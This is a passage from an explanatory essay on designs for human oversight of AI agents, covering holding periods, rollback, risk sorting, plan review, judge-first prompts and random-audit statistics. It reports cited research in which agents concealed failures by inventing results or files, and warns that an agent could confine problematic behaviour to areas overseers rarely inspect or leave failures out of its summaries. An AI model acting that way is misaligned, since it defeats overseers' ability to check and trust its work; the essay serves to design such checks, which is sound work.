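The five-second minimum proposed for autonomous weapons is a very short holding period. Holds of hours or days may be practical for AI agents, but they make errors harder to notice because the action has had no effect yet. Hugging Face and the Citigroup trader both noticed a problem from its effects. With a hold, someone would have had to spot the problem in a list of pending actions.

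If an agent's task has ten steps that depend on one another, a one-hour hold on each adds ten hours. It is usually better to let the agent work on a private copy and hold only the final release.

People can undo an error after seeing its effects, but only if the action is reversible. Gardhouse and colleagues note that rollbacks need a clearly defined "safe state" to return to. If an agent corrupts a customer database at nine in the morning and staff notice at three, restoring the nine o'clock copy also erases six hours of genuine orders, unless staff kept a separate record of them. Other actions have no safe state to restore. Nobody can make strangers forget leaked data, and a bank may not be able to recover a payment once the recipient has spent it.

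A company should therefore sort actions by whether they can be reversed. The agent could edit drafts freely if old versions are kept, but ask a person before deleting the only backup. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval "action gating". It works best when requests are rare enough for people to read each one.

### Sorting by risk

A reviewer who can't check everything can check the riskiest items. The share of defects that review catches is then

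share of defects that the sorter sends × share of those that reviewers notice

If the sorter sends 80% of the defects to people, and they notice 60% of those, review catches 48% of all defects. Even perfect reviewers would catch only 80%, because they never see the rest. AI filters improved accuracy in an experiment by Jain and colleagues, but not in a wider one by Shi and colleagues.

Naito describes three ways to sort submissions by risk, each with a drawback. If people judge the risk, they use up the time that sorting was supposed to save. If an AI judges it, the AI may make the same kinds of mistakes that review is meant to catch. Rules based on things a program can count avoid both problems, but people can evade them, for example by making two payments of $6,000 when payments above $10,000 need a person's approval.

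Mitchell and colleagues warn that an AI agent that can predict what an overseer is unlikely to inspect could confine its problematic behaviour to those areas. They cite research in which agents concealed failures by inventing results or files. It is therefore unwise to let an agent rate the risk of its own actions.

The AI Act also relies on someone to sort systems by risk, and makers usually decide for themselves whether their system is high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. A maker who wrongly decides that a system isn't high-risk may never apply Article 14 to it.

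### Reviewing plans instead of steps

Reviewing an agent's plan takes far less reading than following its work. A person who reads 238 words a minute can read a 500-word plan in about two minutes. If the agent then takes 200 steps and writes 100 words at each, reading everything takes 84 minutes. Claude Code users also reject plans much more often than permission prompts, which may mean they read plans more carefully.

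A reviewer who approves an agent's plan approves only what the agent said it would do. Mitchell and colleagues describe developers who treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's actions. An agent may depart from its plan because a tool fails or it misunderstands an instruction. The plan may also be so vague that a reviewer might approve "Remove the unused files" without realizing that the agent counts last year's accounts as unused.

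A company can enforce part of the plan by turning it into permissions. If the plan is for the agent to edit three files, the agent gets permission to edit only those three and must ask before changing a fourth. These limits don't show whether its edits are correct. To check that, Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the person all the changes together. They also suggest comparing the agent's summary with the raw record of its actions, since the summary may leave out failures.

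### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

People who see a machine's answer first tend to use it as their starting point. A judge-first prompt asks reviewers to record their own answer before they see the machine's.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose which ingredient to replace to reduce a meal's carbohydrates. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. People disliked the designs that worked best, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. Because the main result combines all three designs, it doesn't show how much answering first helps by itself.

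*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before they saw the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer than the others, but they found the AI's advice less useful.

Judging first therefore seems to make people less willing to defer, without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Whether this helps depends on the machine's accuracy. Suppose judging first leads reviewers to correct 30% of the machine's wrong answers but also to change 5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

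| Machine's accuracy | Points gained | Points lost | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 3 | 69% |
| 90% | 3 | 4.5 | 88.5% |

A reviewer who must answer every question before seeing the machine's answer also can't handle more cases than one who works without the machine, except by rushing. Judging first is impractical for long pieces of work, because nobody will write a 5,000-line program to prepare for reviewing one. The reviewer could instead write down which tests the program should pass before looking at the code. Mitchell and colleagues add that a recorded first answer leaves an audit trail. This would help show that a person made a judgment, which a click on "approve" can't do.

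### Random audits

A random audit measures how often a machine makes mistakes without anyone reviewing all of its output. If a share p of items is defective, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p = 3 ÷ n

If n sampled items show no defects, the defect rate is below about 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, a sample of that size would have no defects less than one time in 20. The table assumes each check takes ten minutes.

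| Clean items in the sample | Defect rate is below | Hours of checking | Defects that could remain in a million items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 50 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5,000 | 100 |

The sample size reviewers need doesn't depend on how much the machine produces. Fifty hours of checking give the same 1% bound for 100,000 items as for a billion, so slow reviewers can keep a fast machine under some control. But if one error in 10,000 is too many, the audit takes two and a half working years. And if only one item in a million would cause a disaster, a sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including one.

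The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every defect they see. If they recognise only a share q, the bound rises to 3 ÷ (q × n). In *Looks Fine to Me*, people fixed 39% of silent defects. If auditors recognise the same share, 300 apparently clean items show only that the defect rate is below about 2.6%, and lowering that bound to 1% takes about 770 items. If nobody can recognise a certain kind of defect, a larger sample doesn't help.

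Audits can also check a risk sorter. If the sorter marks 9,500 items as safe and a random sample of 300 contains no defects, the company can estimate that up to about 95 defects could remain among the 9,500. It needs a new sample whenever the machine changes, because the earlier results apply only to the old machine.

Managers can audit reviewers too. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, and giving reviewers who miss planted errors a break or retraining. They warn that employers could use this data to judge performance, and that the measure may stop working once it becomes a target. For example, a reviewer could leave each page open for two minutes without reading it.

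### Combining the designs

A company could set a daily spending limit for an agent that pays invoices, hold payments to new suppliers for two days, and audit a random sample of the rest each month. The limit caps the loss if nobody reacts in time, the hold gives staff a chance to question an unfamiliar supplier, and the audit may reveal errors that the limit and the hold miss.

| Design | Failure it mainly addresses | Where it fails |
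|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the machine may do | No time to act | Harm that nobody foresaw, or that stays within the limits |
| Cap on work admitted for review | Overload | Good work also has to wait |
| Holding period | No time to act | Nobody notices the error before release, or the action can't wait |
| Undo | No time to act | Irreversible actions |
| Sorting by risk | Overload | Dangerous items look ordinary |
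| Reviewing plans | Overload and inattention | The agent departs from the plan |
| Judging first | Deference | The machine is usually right, or the work is too long to do twice |
| Random audits | Overload | Very rare defects, or defects that auditors don't recognise |
| Planted errors and breaks | Inattention | Real errors are harder to spot than planted ones |
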